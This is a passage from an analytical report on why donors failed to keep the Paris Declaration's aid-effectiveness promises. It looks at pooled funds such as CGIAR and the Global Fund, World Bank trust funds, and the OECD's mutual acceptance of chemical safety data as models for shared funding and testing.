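*The Evaluation of the Paris Declaration* (Wood, Betts and colleagues, 2011) reached an independent verdict that was more favourable than the missed targets suggest. It drew on more than 50 studies of 22 recipient countries and 18 donor agencies, and concluded that free-for-alls among donors, common 20 to 25 years earlier, had become rare enough to attract quick criticism. Some of this change must predate the Declaration, since every participant was already reforming its aid before 2005. The Declaration contributed by turning scattered good practice into a common standard that recipient governments could cite when a donor ignored it.

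The best evidence of practical benefits came from health. In a good number of the countries, the evaluators found that reforms of the kind the Declaration promotes had made aid more focused and collaborative, which had plausibly led to better results. They did not have enough evidence to say the same about other fields, and they found little sign that aid and its reforms had led governments to give higher priority to the poorest people.

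The evaluators were disappointed that officials generally spent about as much effort managing aid as before, and in a few cases more. Harmonization itself requires meetings. The OECD reports that the joint approach to health in Mozambique and Tanzania involved so many meetings that participants could lose sight of policy. Donors who hoped to save officials' time should have counted the hours spent on coordination.

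The evaluation probably gives a somewhat flattering picture, because countries and agencies volunteered for it and those keen on reform were presumably more likely to volunteer. The World Bank and the European Commission did not take part directly, and the evaluators studied donors in less depth than recipients.

Wood and colleagues also offer a clue to why recipients changed more than donors did. Recipient governments kept up many of the reforms, such as better accounts and fairer public purchasing, because these were useful with or without aid. Donors had less to gain from the changes they had promised, and several things to lose.

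### What donors stood to lose

Most of the evidence about donors' motives comes from what officials told surveyors and evaluators, or from commentators who know the aid system well. It shows which obstacles people noticed, but it isn't a reliable guide to which mattered most.

Donors stood to lose visible credit for their projects. In an OECD review of the health sector, donors listed pressure to demonstrate results, worries about losing influence, and inflexible rules among their reasons for not harmonizing. A minister can more easily point to a clinic that her country built than to a 6% share of a national health plan. Researchers have suggested the wish to "fly the flag" as a cause of unpredictable aid, and it would also discourage donors from harmonizing.

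Donors also value control over the timing of aid. Perakis argues that governments like to be able to grant or withhold money as political pressures change, and that aid agencies like having day-to-day power over it. She cites an estimate that this discretion reduces the value of aid by 15–20%. Donors who accept a loss of that size must either value the discretion a good deal or hardly notice the loss because it falls on people who can't vote in their elections. The signatories had promised to raise the share of aid that arrived on schedule from 42% to 71%, but by 2010 it had reached only 43%.

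Commercial interests are easiest to see in tied aid, which the recipient must spend on goods or services from the donor's country or a limited group of countries. Donors had promised to reduce this practice, but across the 78 countries they made no progress, and 86% of aid was untied in 2010. But some donors changed considerably between 2005 and 2009. Three raised their untied share by ten percentage points or more, while four others let theirs fall by at least that much. Since most aid was already untied, commercial interests can explain only part of the failure to harmonize.

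Diplomatic interests seem to have mattered most in fragile states. The OECD found that foreign policy and security aims often affected how donors used aid there, and that the people in charge of those aims often did not share their priorities with aid officials. Donors who agree on how to run a school programme may still disagree about which side of a conflict should get the schools.

### Rules made at headquarters

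Donor staff in recipient countries often told the OECD that rules from their headquarters made it harder to harmonize aid. Some regulations barred a donor from using common procedures. Many donor governments approved aid budgets one year at a time, which made it hard to promise money for a longer plan. Some donors, notably the European Commission, had to revise their legislation before they could hand a programme over to another donor.

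The differences between types of donor fit this explanation. In the 32 countries, multilateral organizations provided 58% of their aid through common arrangements, compared with 38% for individual governments. Multilateral organizations depend less on yearly budget votes and have less reason to publicize a particular country's role or help its exporters, so the comparison supports several of the explanations. The comparison is rough because the donors worked in different countries and fields.

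Donors could argue that their caution was reasonable because some recipients had weak or corrupt administrations. Brookings takes this argument seriously, since the Declaration relied on recipient governments to lead and many of them, especially in fragile states, lacked the capacity or the will. Consistent with this, donors in 12 fragile states had about 11 parallel project units for every $100 million of aid to the government, compared with four in the survey as a whole.

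However, the OECD found that donors did not consistently rely more on recipients' systems as those systems improved, and in some countries donors used them less. Caution about badly run finance ministries does not explain this pattern, which suggests that weak administration was not the main obstacle.

In education, donors made 57% of their missions jointly and did 80% of their analysis together, well above the general targets. The OECD attributes this to strong national education plans, which donors could coordinate around. This suggests that recipients can do a lot to improve coordination by planning well, though planning might help less in fields where the work is harder to divide up.

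### No penalty for breaking the promise

Donors may discuss cutting aid to a recipient government that misses the targets they set for it, but Perakis argues that little happens when donors miss their own. An international promise makes bad practice slightly more embarrassing, though not enough to change a government's decisions. The OECD's Development Assistance Committee, which is made up of donor governments, was responsible for tracking whether donors kept their promises, and it called the results "sobering". Perakis thinks an independent watchdog would have shown more outrage.

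Wood and colleagues urged donors to put more pressure on the "free-riders" among them. Such pressure works best when every donor would gain if all complied, as fishing fleets do when they all respect a catch limit. Donors may gain much less from harmonizing their aid.

Suppose ten donors each send one mission a year to the same ministry, and each mission takes ten days of officials' time, or 100 days in total. If the donors visited together, the ministry might need only 20 days, but each donor would have to spend perhaps four extra days agreeing on dates and questions. The ministry would save 80 days and the donors would lose 40. Joint missions would save time overall, but the donors would be worse off even if all of them took part, so they have little selfish reason to hold one another to the agreement.

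Some forms of harmonization can save donors money, as when two donors commission one study instead of two. Yet the share of analysis done jointly rose by only three percentage points. This suggests that donors cared about convenience and control even when cooperation would have been cheaper, or that they wanted answers to different questions.

If this reasoning is right, pressure has to come from people burdened by separate procedures or from people who care about them. A recipient government can refuse overlapping missions, and some countries have set quiet periods so that officials can prepare the budget without donor visits. But a poor country may hesitate to turn away a donor it depends on. Voters in donor countries could also demand better practice, though few are likely to know how many missions their government sends. Brookings concludes that the Declaration offered a bureaucratic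 solution to a largely political problem, and that few heads of aid agencies had enough political backing at home to keep the commitments they had signed.

### New funders kept arriving

While donors were trying to work together more closely, their number was growing. According to the World Bank's *Insights on proliferation and fragmentation to boost aid effectiveness during crises*, the number of countries and multilateral institutions that provided official finance rose by 50% between 2000 and 2019, and the number of separate entities within them, such as ministries and agencies, rose by 162%. The share of recipient countries dealing with more than 60 such entities rose from 55% in 2009 to 78% in 2019.

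The World Bank's figures fit the common complaint among aid commentators that new agencies open and old ones never close, but they do not prove it, because they show only the net change. A rise of 162% could still include a fair number of closures. Donors do sometimes leave individual countries. Around 2011, several governments were preparing to end their programmes in countries such as India and Indonesia, and Australia had arranged for New Zealand to manage its aid to the Cook Islands. Closing an agency is presumably harder, because its staff and the groups it funds would object, while the finance ministry would gain little.

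The growth in the number of funders is also less alarming given how much funding grew. Official finance rose by 187% after inflation, so the average entity had about 10% more to spend in 2019 than in 2000. However, the average transaction fell from $2.2 million in 2000 to $1.4 million in 2009 and then stayed at about that level.

The World Bank's later *Aid Efficiency at a Glance* (2024) gives another reason not to describe the trend as a steady decline. Between 2012–16 and 2017–21, aid to low-income countries grew by 21%, while the number of donor agencies grew by 14% and the number of transactions by 16%. By these measures, fragmentation had stabilized or eased slightly, although the burden on particular countries still grew.

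Donors combined little of their money. From 2012 to 2019, pooled funding and core contributions, which an institution can spend as it sees fit, made up about 17% of official finance. More than 70% still went to separate projects.

### Accra and Busan

The signatories knew well before 2010 that they were not on track to meet the targets. After the 2008 survey, they met in Accra, Ghana, and agreed on an Agenda for Action. Donors promised to consider recipients' own financial systems first when deciding how to deliver aid. They also promised to reduce fragmentation by dividing the work among themselves, and to begin talks by June 2009 on which donors should work in which countries.

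This promise addressed fragmentation more directly than anything in the Paris targets, but it had no target or indicator of its own. Technical experts held talks, but political leaders largely stayed out. By 2009, according to the OECD, there were almost 4,000 pairings of a donor with a recipient country, and the smaller half of these pairings accounted for just 5% of aid. Between 2005 and 2009, the average number of donors per sector in each recipient country rose from 7.4 to 9.6.

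Some recipients tried to divide the work among donors themselves. Rwanda's government mapped what each donor was doing, consulted on their strengths and weaknesses, and steered them towards fewer sectors. The change still had to wait for existing projects to finish, because leaving a sector halfway through a project may do more harm than staying. Officials in Cambodia, Laos and Pakistan preferred to keep their donors and bring them into common programmes, which was a sensible choice for a government worried about depending on one or two donors.

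The next meeting took place in Busan, South Korea, at the end of 2011, two months after the OECD published the survey results. Perakis doubted beforehand that another conference and communiqué could change the politics behind the failure. The new Global Partnership for Effective Development Co-operation included a wider range of participants, such as businesses and civil society groups. Its principles are country ownership, a focus on results, inclusive partnerships, and transparency and mutual accountability. Harmonization, a separate principle in Paris, is no longer on the list.

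The partnership's first progress report gave Perakis's doubts some support. According to a summary by Development Finance International, an advisory group, donors had made virtually no progress since 2010 on untying aid or using recipients' systems. They had done better at publishing information and at getting their aid into recipients' budgets. A donor gives up less control by publishing a figure than by letting someone else spend the money, which may be why transparency improved first.

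### After the cuts of 2025 and 2026

Aid from the members of the OECD's donor committee fell to $174.3 billion in 2025, according to the UN Statistics Division's *Partnerships for the Goals*. *Aid is shrinking* (Otterstedt and De Fraia, 2026) puts the drop at more than 23%, the steepest on record, and cites a forecast of a further 6.9% fall in 2026. The two falls together would leave aid about 28% below its 2024 level.

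The quality of cooperation has worsened too. The OECD's *Making Development Co‑operation More Effective Progress Report 2026* (2026) assesses 28 recipient countries and 24 donor governments and finds that 62% of them have declined on its overall measure. Only seven recipients and eight donors reported progress. The untied share of aid fell from 82% in 2017 to 79% in 2024, and the share recorded in recipients' budgets fell from 61% in 2018 to 41% in 2026. That second share was also 41% in the 2010 survey, so much of the improvement since then may have disappeared, although the two exercises cover different countries. The cuts can't be the whole explanation, because the latest round of monitoring began in 2023.

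Even the progress on transparency now looks less secure. Forster (2026) reports in *Donors promise new partnerships; their data says otherwise* that the largest donors are publishing less about their future plans. A finance ministry needs those plans most when aid is falling, because it has to decide which clinics and salaries to fund itself.

The most active successor to the Paris approach is a series of "Action Dialogues", which 27 countries have held. The recipient's government leads each dialogue, which ends with a published list of each participant's commitments. When monitoring began in Zambia, the national budget recorded only 9% of the aid meant for the public sector, and about a quarter of donors shared their spending plans for the next three years. In 2025, donors there agreed to share those plans, and the government agreed to report to parliament every year on the aid it receives.

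These promises are more specific than those made in Paris, and a Zambian member of parliament can check whether donors keep them. A donor that ignores them still faces no formal penalty. It is too early to tell whether local scrutiny will influence donors more than international embarrassment did.

There is little sign so far that falling budgets are reducing fragmentation by forcing donors to concentrate on fewer countries. *The 2026 Development Leaders Conference* (Gavas and Casadevall Bellés, 2026) reports from an October meeting of aid officials in Madrid that much of the response to cuts has been to do the same things with less money. If a donor keeps all its programmes and cuts each by 28%, recipients will have as many agreements to negotiate and reports to write as before, for 72% of the money.

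## When has pooling donors' money worked?

A pooled fund can spare recipients much of the separate paperwork that the Paris Declaration failed to reduce, but only if donors let other people decide where their money goes. CGIAR, a network of agricultural research centres, set up such a fund in 2010 and still gets only about a third of its money through pooled channels. The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria has done much better with many of the same donors. The comparison suggests that pools last when donors agree on a fairly narrow purpose and the rules give them few chances to choose which recipients their money supports.

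### How a pooled fund works

Donors typically sign agreements with a trustee, which holds their contributions in a single fund. A council that includes donors approves a budget, the fund pays the organizations that do the work, and those organizations report to all the donors at once.

The hardest step is often estimating how much money will arrive. In its budget for 2026, CGIAR (2025) listed $214.1 million of new pooled money that donors had paid, promised or discussed, of which only $30.6 million had arrived. It counted signed dollar commitments in full, but took 5% off looser pledges, a further 4% off money in other currencies, and 15% off money still under discussion. This left $201.7 million.

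A CGIAR (2025) update on its research describes how the money that donors had not earmarked was divided. The gene banks, which preserve samples of crop varieties, came first and received their full $26.5 million. Three support programmes then got the minimum they needed to function. The research programmes shared the rest according to the benefits CGIAR expected from them by 2040, and none could fall below 60% of its 2025 funding. The centres had proposed more than $400 million of work, but only about $177 million was available to pay for it.

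A donor that gives unearmarked money has little say in these choices. It also gets less public credit, and it may share the blame for a project it would not have chosen.

In return, the donor has fewer grants to manage. Jonathan Wadsworth, then executive secretary of the CGIAR fund's council, gives an example in *Brief history of the CGIAR Fund*, a 2016 CGIAR discussion paper. Late in the year, the British government sometimes topped up its contribution with money that other programmes had not spent. This was convenient for Britain, but a research centre can't rely on uncertain year-end money to hire a plant breeder for five years.

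### Budget support and European politics

General budget support requires donors to give up the most control. They pay money into the recipient government's budget, and the government spends it through its own systems, as it does tax revenue.

Budget support fell from 19% to 11% of aid commitments between 2001 and 2019 (Nishio 2023, *Insights on the Proliferation and Fragmentation of Aid in the Health Sector*, a World Bank presentation). Reviewers had found credible evidence that it was effective, so poor results alone are unlikely to explain the fall.

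Much of the explanation seems to lie in donor countries. Koch, Leiderer and colleagues (2017) argue in *The rise and demise of European budget support* that the Paris Declaration assumed donors could act collectively and overlooked their political and institutional incentives. A German Development Institute paper, *Foreign aid and the domestic politics of European budget support*, examined 15 European donors from 2002 to 2012. It found that government ideology, economic conditions and the structure of the bureaucracy in donor countries heavily influenced how much budget support they gave. Recipient governments can improve their accounts, but they have little influence over politics in donor countries.

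The European Union, however, still ran €11.1 billion of budget support programmes in 2023, according to the Center for Global Development's *Why Is the EU Still Giving Grants to Countries that Could Borrow*. The EU may find it easier to continue this support because it pays from a common budget, so no single government has to defend each payment to its voters.

The OECD's *EU macro financial assistance and budget support for economic stability and reforms* notes that the EU has also suspended or reduced payments after political crises. Having several donors protects a recipient less when they act together, because they may all stop paying after the same scandal.

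### CGIAR before it had a fund

CGIAR resembles AI safety research more closely than the other cases, because its donors pay many separate centres for research that people around the world can use. Donors founded it in 1971 to expand the work of four centres that the Rockefeller and Ford foundations had supported. By 2003, it had 62 members and 16 centres. An independent committee of scientists recommended how to divide the money among the centres.

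The committee had less money to divide as donors attached more restrictions. *The CGIAR at 31* (2003), by the World Bank's evaluation department, reports that restricted funding rose from 36% of the total in 1992 to 57% in 2001.

The Bank had made this worse. Until a funding crisis in 1993–94, it used its own contribution to fill the gaps that other donors left in the scientists' plan. It then switched to matching whatever other donors gave, including money for work outside that plan. Suppose two programmes need $40 million each, other donors have given $30 million to the first and $10 million to the second, and the Bank has $40 million to spend. Filling the gaps would fully fund both programmes, while matching would leave the first with $60 million and the second with $20 million.

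| | Popular programme | Neglected programme |
|---|---|---|
| Need | $40 million | $40 million |
| From other donors | $30 million | $10 million |
| Total if the Bank fills gaps | $40 million | $40 million |
| Total if the Bank matches gifts | $60 million | $20 million |

Matching other donors' contributions doubles the imbalance that filling gaps would correct. Matching was appealing in a crisis partly because it gives centres a reason to raise more money. But contributions still fell by 1.8% a year after inflation between 1992 and 2001, or about 15% in total.

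Spending on research to raise farm productivity fell much faster, by 6.5% a year, so by 2001 it had lost nearly half its value. The evaluators considered this a serious mistake because productivity research had the best record of reducing poverty. The Bank's managers agreed that restrictions had diverted some centres from their core research, but thought it might be too sweeping to say that CGIAR had lost focus. Several expert panels had urged it to work on natural resources as well, and the intensive farming it had promoted had damaged soil and water.

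The gene banks are a clearer example of harm. They held 600,000 samples that could be useful to breeders anywhere, but were short of money. No donor gets much credit for storing old seeds, and each can hope that another will pay.

### One fund with three windows

CGIAR set up its fund in 2010, explicitly following the ideas of the Paris Declaration. The plan was for a single pool, but some donors wanted to choose which research programmes they supported, in some cases because their agencies could pay for forestry or health research from separate budgets. Others wanted to keep supporting particular centres, for historical or geopolitical reasons, and also wanted to qualify for seats on the fund's council. The fund therefore opened with three "windows":

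- Window 1, for money without earmarks;
- Window 2, for money that a donor earmarks for a programme;
- Window 3, for money that a donor gives to a particular centre.

Donors could also make grants to centres outside the fund altogether.

Window 3 was supposed to be temporary, but donors objected strongly whenever anyone suggested closing it. Its share of the fund rose from 16% in 2011 to 55% in 2015, while Window 1's share fell from 66% to 22%. Grants outside the fund stayed at about $500 million a year, so Wadsworth suspected that Window 3 had mainly attracted money that donors might otherwise have pooled.

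The fund was not a complete failure. CGIAR's annual spending grew by 68% to reach $1.1 billion in 2014, compared with 51% over the previous five years. Wadsworth thinks the fund probably helped, though he acknowledges that nobody knows what donors would have given without it. Donors were also paying more attention to agriculture after the 2008 food price crisis.

However, the fund did not change how much freedom CGIAR had over its money.

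| Year | Share of funding | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 64% | Money without restrictions |
| 2001 | 43% | Money without restrictions |
| 2010 | 34% | Unrestricted support for centres |
| 2014 | 35% | Windows 1 and 2 |
| 2021 | 33% | Windows 1 and 2, as a share of spending |
| 2025 | About 33% | Windows 1 and 2 |

The later figures overstate the success of pooling because they include Window 2, which donors earmark. CGIAR's *Inception Report Working Group on Incentives for Portfolio Funding (W1/2)* (2025) records that Window 1 supplied only a third of the pooled money, so unearmarked contributions were about 11% of CGIAR's funding.

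This was far from CGIAR's plan. Its reform called for half of all funding to be pooled by the end of 2022 and 70% by the end of 2024 (CGIAR, 2019). CGIAR discontinued Window 2 as part of the reform (CGIAR, *2022 Financial Highlights and Dashboards*, 2023), but by 2025 Window 2 was back and supplied two thirds of the pooled money.

The shortage of pooled money also affected the research. CGIAR Advisory Services' *Synthesis Learning from a Decade of CGIAR Research Programs* (2021) concluded that the pooled funds, Windows 1 and 2, were too small to hold the large programmes together. A programme on climate change did well, but three programmes that studied whole farming and fishing systems did not continue into a second phase.

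### Why donors avoided the pool

Some of the fund's rules discouraged donors from pooling. When a donor earmarked extra money for a programme through Window 2, the fund automatically reduced that programme's share of Window 1 by the same amount. If a programme was due $20 million and a donor added $2 million, the programme still received $20 million in total. CGIAR (2019) called this a strong disincentive to give more.

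The rule also served a good purpose by letting the fund use unearmarked money to even out funding between popular and neglected programmes, as the World Bank had once done. But evening out funding conflicts with respecting donors' choices in any pool that accepts earmarked money. If managers respond to an earmarked gift by moving other money away from that programme, the donor's choice makes no difference, and if they leave the other money where it is, donors set the priorities.

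Donors to Window 1 also paid more than their share of the running costs. CGIAR charges every contribution 2% for shared functions such as finance, audit and evaluation. The rate dates from 2017 and does not cover the costs, so Window 1 makes up the difference. In the 2026 budget, the shortfall uses about $20 million of the $104 million of unearmarked money. A donor that pays only for its own project benefits from the same audits and evaluations for 2%. At the working group's first meeting, the World Bank's representative raised this as a free-rider problem.

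CGIAR rewards pooling with influence. To qualify for a voting seat on the council, a donor must contribute an average of $10 million a year, but each dollar in Window 1, which is unearmarked, counts as three, and each dollar in Window 2 counts as two. A donor can qualify with about $3.3 million a year of unearmarked money. This may attract small donors, but a donor that already spends $10 million a year on its own projects qualifies anyway and gains no additional seat by pooling.

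Mendes (2025), in *Report Working Group on Incentives for Portfolio Funding (W1/2)*, proposes raising the threshold gradually and removing the limit on the number of seats. He also recommends reviewing the 2% charge and extending any new rate to separately funded projects by 2028. These changes would make pooling less of a bad deal for donors, but would not give them the control many want.

### What unearmarked money could still do

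In the 2026 budget, earmarked contributions to the gene banks fell from $8.8 million to $6.5 million. Managers raised the unearmarked contribution from $17.7 million to $20.0 million, so the total did not change. The gene banks were much better placed than in 2003, when they were short of money and nobody had enough freedom to make up the shortfall.

The old disincentive remains, though. If donors give the gene banks the extra $0.6 million projected in CGIAR's more optimistic plan, the gene banks lose the same amount of unearmarked money. This may be reasonable for gene banks, because they need a steady income more than an occasional good year.

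This protection meant cuts to other programmes, and plant breeding lost 40% of its pooled funding in one year. Pooling makes it possible to protect chosen programmes, but it doesn't replace the money lost when donors leave. CGIAR (2024) had planned on $308 million of new pooled money that year, so the $201.7 million in the 2026 plan is about 35% less.

### Nine hundred funds under one roof

Earmarking has gone much further at the World Bank. A trust fund is money that one or more donors give the Bank to manage for a particular purpose, often with its own rules and governing committee. Reinsberg, Michaelowa and Eichenauer report in *The rise of multi-bi aid and the proliferation of trust funds* (2014) that the Bank had more than 900 active trust funds in June 2013. Across all international development organizations, earmarked contributions of this kind came to $19 billion in 2012, almost 60%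 as much as ordinary multilateral aid.

One example is the Nordic Trust Fund, a $20 million fund that Scandinavian countries set up to bring human rights into the World Bank's projects. Human rights can be controversial at the Bank, but neither the fund nor its individual projects formally needed the board's approval, so the donors got work that the full membership might not have agreed to. Whether one sees this as a healthy way around a cautious board or a way for rich countries to buy influence depends partly on one's view of the cause.

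The Bank's departments have reason to accept such money, because a trust fund lets them grow and makes them less dependent on senior managers. The Bank as a whole bears part of the cost, since the fees often don't cover the administration.

The fragmentation index can miss fragmentation among funds held at the same institution. A country that receives all its aid through ten equal trust funds at the World Bank scores 0 if an analyst counts the Bank as one donor and 0.9 if the analyst counts each fund separately. The second score is closer to what officials experience if each fund has its own application, committee and report.

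Reinsberg and colleagues find that trust funds bring in additional money and can help donors harmonize their work. Trust funds let donors share risks in a country that has just come out of a war, respond quickly to an emergency, or help places that the Bank can't ordinarily fund, such as the West Bank and Gaza. But donors usually keep their existing programmes when they join a trust fund, so the recipient has one more donor to deal with. A fund would probably make things easier for the recipient if it replaced, say, five separate projects.

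### One more fund for the health ministry

Critics make the same objection to large funds with a single purpose. The Global Fund covers three diseases, and Gavi pays for vaccines in poorer countries. Both coordinate their own donors, but a health ministry has to deal with both funds as well as the donors that were already there. Nishio argues that such funds have had many advantages but have not prepared countries for problems like ageing populations and pandemics, which need health systems that can treat many conditions. In 2019, only 15% of health aid went to strengthening health systems.

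The World Bank has a stake in this argument, though that doesn't make the argument wrong. Nishio was a vice president there, and the Bank competes with these funds for donors' money. Its main lending arms' share of health aid fell from 14% in 2000 to 6% in 2019, while the share from Gavi and the Global Fund grew from 1% to 14%. The presentation recommends a facility that the Bank hosts as the alternative.

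Defenders of the funds can reply that a ministry would otherwise deal with each donor separately. When twelve donors join one fund, the number of funders the ministry deals with falls from twelve to one if they all close their own AIDS programmes, but rises to thirteen if they all keep them.

The presentation's figures suggest that some donors shifted their money. The share of health aid that donors other than the United States provided through their own programmes fell from 28% in 2000 to 15% in 2019, while the American share rose slightly. But health aid grew greatly over this period, so a smaller share doesn't mean that donors closed any programmes. Settling that question would require counting programmes in particular countries.

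Governments and health funds responded to these complaints with the Lusaka Agenda of December 2023, which calls on the funds to work together more closely and to support countries' own plans and primary health care. A good measure of progress would be whether a ministry can send Gavi and the Global Fund the same plan, budget and annual report.

### What the more durable pools have in common

Wadsworth asked why the Global Fund could severely restrict earmarking and still secure much more long-term funding than CGIAR, from many of the same donors. Part of the answer is probably the Global Fund's narrow purpose. A donor that pays to fight three diseases already knows roughly what it is buying, so it has less need to choose projects. CGIAR works on everything from fish farming to government policy, so a minister who cares about forests may reasonably worry that her money will go to cattle. The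 drawback of narrow funds is that someone has to coordinate them, usually the recipient.

Restricting earmarking from the start also helps. CGIAR found it very hard to take Window 3 away from donors that had become used to it. A fund that can't attract donors without some earmarking can at least limit it. Under CGIAR's current rules, a donor that wants to direct a dollar to a specific area of work must usually give another dollar with looser restrictions or none.

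Pools also need donors to commit for several years. Between 2011 and 2015, formal multi-year agreements never covered more than 40% of the CGIAR fund's annual receipts. Wadsworth recommended a permanent reserve of at least 20–30% of annual receipts, which would help with late payments but not with the loss of a major donor. Budget support shows that a pool may lose funding when donor governments change, even if it has a good record with recipients.

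These lessons come from a handful of cases that differ widely. The Global Fund's strict rules may be a result of its popularity as much as a reason for it, since donors who badly wanted to fight AIDS may have accepted terms they would have refused elsewhere. A fund with the same rules but a less popular cause might stay small. Before setting up a fund, its founders could ask each donor which existing programmes it would close to join. If the answer is none, the new fund will probably add to recipients' workload.

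## When have governments or donors accepted a single shared test?

Since 1981, members of the OECD have had a legal duty to accept one another's safety data on chemicals. A company can test a new pesticide once and use the results to seek approval on several continents. Few other shared tests are accepted so fully. Many donors use the same method to assess how well a government manages its money, but any of them may still run its own review. Countries that recognize each other's security tests on computer products narrowed that recognition in 2014. These differences in acceptance seem to depend mostly on who pays when someone repeats a test and on whether the people relying on a result can check how another country produced it.

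### Three levels of agreement

Testers can agree on a common method for running a test. They can also gather evidence that their results are comparable, for example by sending the same sample to several laboratories and checking that the answers match. The authorities that rely on tests can bind themselves to accept results that others produced.

Only an obligation to accept other countries' studies reliably removes duplicate testing. According to the OECD's *Saving Costs in Chemicals Management*, a study of how repeated doses of a chemical affect animals can cost about €316,000. If three countries each demand their own study, the company pays about €948,000. That total stays the same even if the countries agree on how to run the study and their laboratories have shown that they get matching results. It falls to €316,000 only if two of the countries accept the third's study.

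A common method can make repeated work cheaper without eliminating it. When a pesticide company applies for approval in a second country, preparing the application costs about 60% as much as the first one did, or 30% if the company used the OECD's standard format the first time.

Regulators can also accept foreign results without being obliged to, and the OECD assumes that they would accept about two thirds. But an obligation lets companies plan. Without one, a company that can't predict which studies a regulator will refuse may repeat more of them than it needs to.

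### The duty to accept chemical safety data

The OECD's Mutual Acceptance of Data system began with the *Decision of the Council concerning the Mutual Acceptance of Data* (1981). The Decision requires members to accept safety data from another member if the laboratory used the OECD's Test Guidelines and followed its Principles of Good Laboratory Practice. It recommends, but does not require, that members use those guidelines and principles in their own testing. A country may therefore prefer a different test at home, but it can't reject a foreign study for using the OECD's.

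According to the OECD's *Council Acts on Mutual Acceptance of Data*, a Decision legally binds every OECD member that does not abstain when the council adopts it, while a Recommendation has only "great moral force". Donors' promises in the Paris Declaration had roughly the same force as a Recommendation.

The Test Guidelines contain more than 160 methods, which cover a chemical's physical properties, its effects on health and wildlife, how it breaks down, and the residues that pesticides leave. The Principles of Good Laboratory Practice deal with how a laboratory organizes its work. Each study has a director who is responsible for all of it, and the staff who check its quality must be independent of the people running it. The laboratory keeps its original records so that an inspector can trace a result long after the study ended. Governments wanted such rules because some had discovered in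 the 1970s that laboratories were submitting fraudulent studies, according to the OECD (2015).

Keeping the methods apart from the rules of conduct has made the system easier to update. The OECD has amended the Test Guidelines almost every year, while it has revised the Principles only once, in 1997. In 2018, its council allowed a technical committee to amend the guidelines, so ambassadors no longer have to approve each new method.

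Acceptance here means only that a regulator cannot ask a company to repeat a valid study. The regulator can still interpret the results in its own way, demand further tests if the evidence is incomplete or contradictory, and refuse to let the product on the market. Two regulators could read the same study of liver damage in rats exposed to a pesticide, and one could approve the pesticide while the other bans it. National authorities also decide which kinds of data a company must supply.

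This narrowness probably explains much of the system's appeal. A regulator that accepts foreign data still makes every decision its voters are likely to care about, whereas a donor that joins a pooled fund lets others decide where its money goes.

### Inspecting the inspectors

Each participating country that wants others to accept its data needs a national programme that inspects laboratories and audits some of their studies. About every ten years, two or three inspectors from other countries visit the programme. They read its documents and watch a full inspection, then report to a working group that includes the other programmes.

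Countries outside the OECD can join, but they must agree to accept other countries' data before anyone has to accept theirs. A newcomer then sets up its inspection programme, while its staff attend training courses and observe evaluations elsewhere. Once it passes an evaluation, everyone in the system must accept its laboratories' data. By 2015, Argentina, Brazil, India, Malaysia, Singapore and South Africa had completed this process.

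Even OECD members aren't guaranteed that other countries must accept their data. The OECD's *National GLP Compliance Monitoring Programmes* lists Chile and Iceland as having to accept other countries' data, although no country has to accept theirs. Recognition can also be limited to certain products. Other countries must accept Argentina's data on industrial chemicals, pesticides and biocides (products such as disinfectants), but they don't have to accept its data on medicines.

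These rules reward countries that build a competent inspectorate, because regulators abroad will then accept their laboratories' work. The Paris Declaration offered donors no comparable reward. The weak point is the ten-year interval, during which an inspectorate could lose its best staff or much of its budget without the others noticing.

### How much the system saves

The OECD most recently estimated, in 2019, that its chemical safety work saves governments and companies about €310 million a year after costs. The figure covers the whole programme, including shared software and report formats, but most of the savings come from companies not having to repeat tests.

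| Source of savings | € million a year |
|---|---|
| Tests on new pesticides | 206.9 |
| Tests on new biocides | 61.3 |
| Tests on new industrial chemicals | 44.7 |
| Shared formats for pesticide applications and reviews | 4.2 |
| Tests on existing chemicals | 0.8 |
| Total | 317.9 |
| Cost of the programme | −8.4 |
| Net savings | 309.5 |

The pesticide figure comes from a short formula. Let n be the number of new pesticides a year, c the cost of testing one, r the number of regions where companies sell it, and p the share of foreign data that regulators would refuse if the system did not exist. Then:

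Savings = n × c × (r − 1) × p

Surveys of governments and companies put n at 11, c at €21.5 million, r at 3.5 and p at 35%. Testing all 11 pesticides once costs 11 × €21.5 million, or €236.5 million. Multiplying that by 2.5 further regions and by 0.35 gives €206.9 million.

The refusal rate is the least certain number, because nobody can observe what regulators would refuse without the system. The OECD considers 35% conservative because it thinks regulators would be unlikely to accept so much data from methods that differ from their own. But the rate comes from surveys of companies that benefit from the system and may overrate it. Without the system, companies might also have designed single studies to satisfy several regulators. If the true rate were 10%, the savings on pesticides would be €59 million.

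If regulators would otherwise refuse only 2% of foreign pesticide data, the programme would save about €12 million, more than the €8.4 million that governments and the OECD spend on its staff, travel and meetings. The €8.4 million excludes national inspections and what laboratories spend on following the rules. Some of that spending would exist without the programme, since governments had good reason to inspect laboratories after the frauds of the 1970s.

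The €310 million estimate reflects the combined benefit of common methods, good laboratory practice and the legal duty, rather than the duty alone, because it assumes that without the system each region would have developed slightly different methods and regulators would have refused data for that reason. The table shows that shared formats save little on their own, at just over 1% of the total.

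The savings have grown since the OECD's previous estimate of €177 million, published in 2010, but nearly half of the increase comes from counting biocides for the first time. The cost of running the programme fell by about half over the same period, largely because conference calls replaced many meetings. The savings are far larger than the cost of the meetings, mainly because a single pesticide costs so much to test, whereas aid donors had found that coordination could take up as much of officials' time as it saved.

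The savings are smaller for governments. Reviewing the data on a new pesticide and writing a report takes nearly two years of one person's time, and starting from another country's report saves about half of that. Regulators who trust each other's data still want to do much of the analysis themselves.

### Paying to show that a method is reliable

Before regulators can trust a new testing method, someone has to show that it works outside the laboratory that invented it. This usually means having several laboratories repeat the same experiments, which few people want to pay for. The OECD's *Resources for the validation of testing methods for chemicals* reports that most academic researchers are not interested in this work, because repeated experiments are hard to publish and do little for a career. Small companies that invent methods have to find investors to fund the work.

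In 2023, the OECD called on governments to provide urgent funding. In a statement cited by the US National Toxicology Program, the officials who coordinate the guidelines in each country warned that the funding shortage was holding back methods that could protect people better and use fewer animals.

The system is worth hundreds of millions of euros a year but can't fund this work, because the savings go mostly to companies that sell pesticides and biocides, while whoever develops a method has to pay to prove it. Each government can also wait for another to pay, since all of them can use the method afterwards. CGIAR's gene banks ran short of money for much the same reason.

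### PEFA, a shared assessment without a duty

Donors that pay money into a government's budget want to know whether the government plans its spending, keeps proper accounts and audits them. By the late 1990s, several donors were checking this separately. The World Bank reviewed countries' public spending and accounting systems, and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) reported on the openness of their budgets. The two also assessed whether heavily indebted poor countries could track how they spent the money freed by debt relief.

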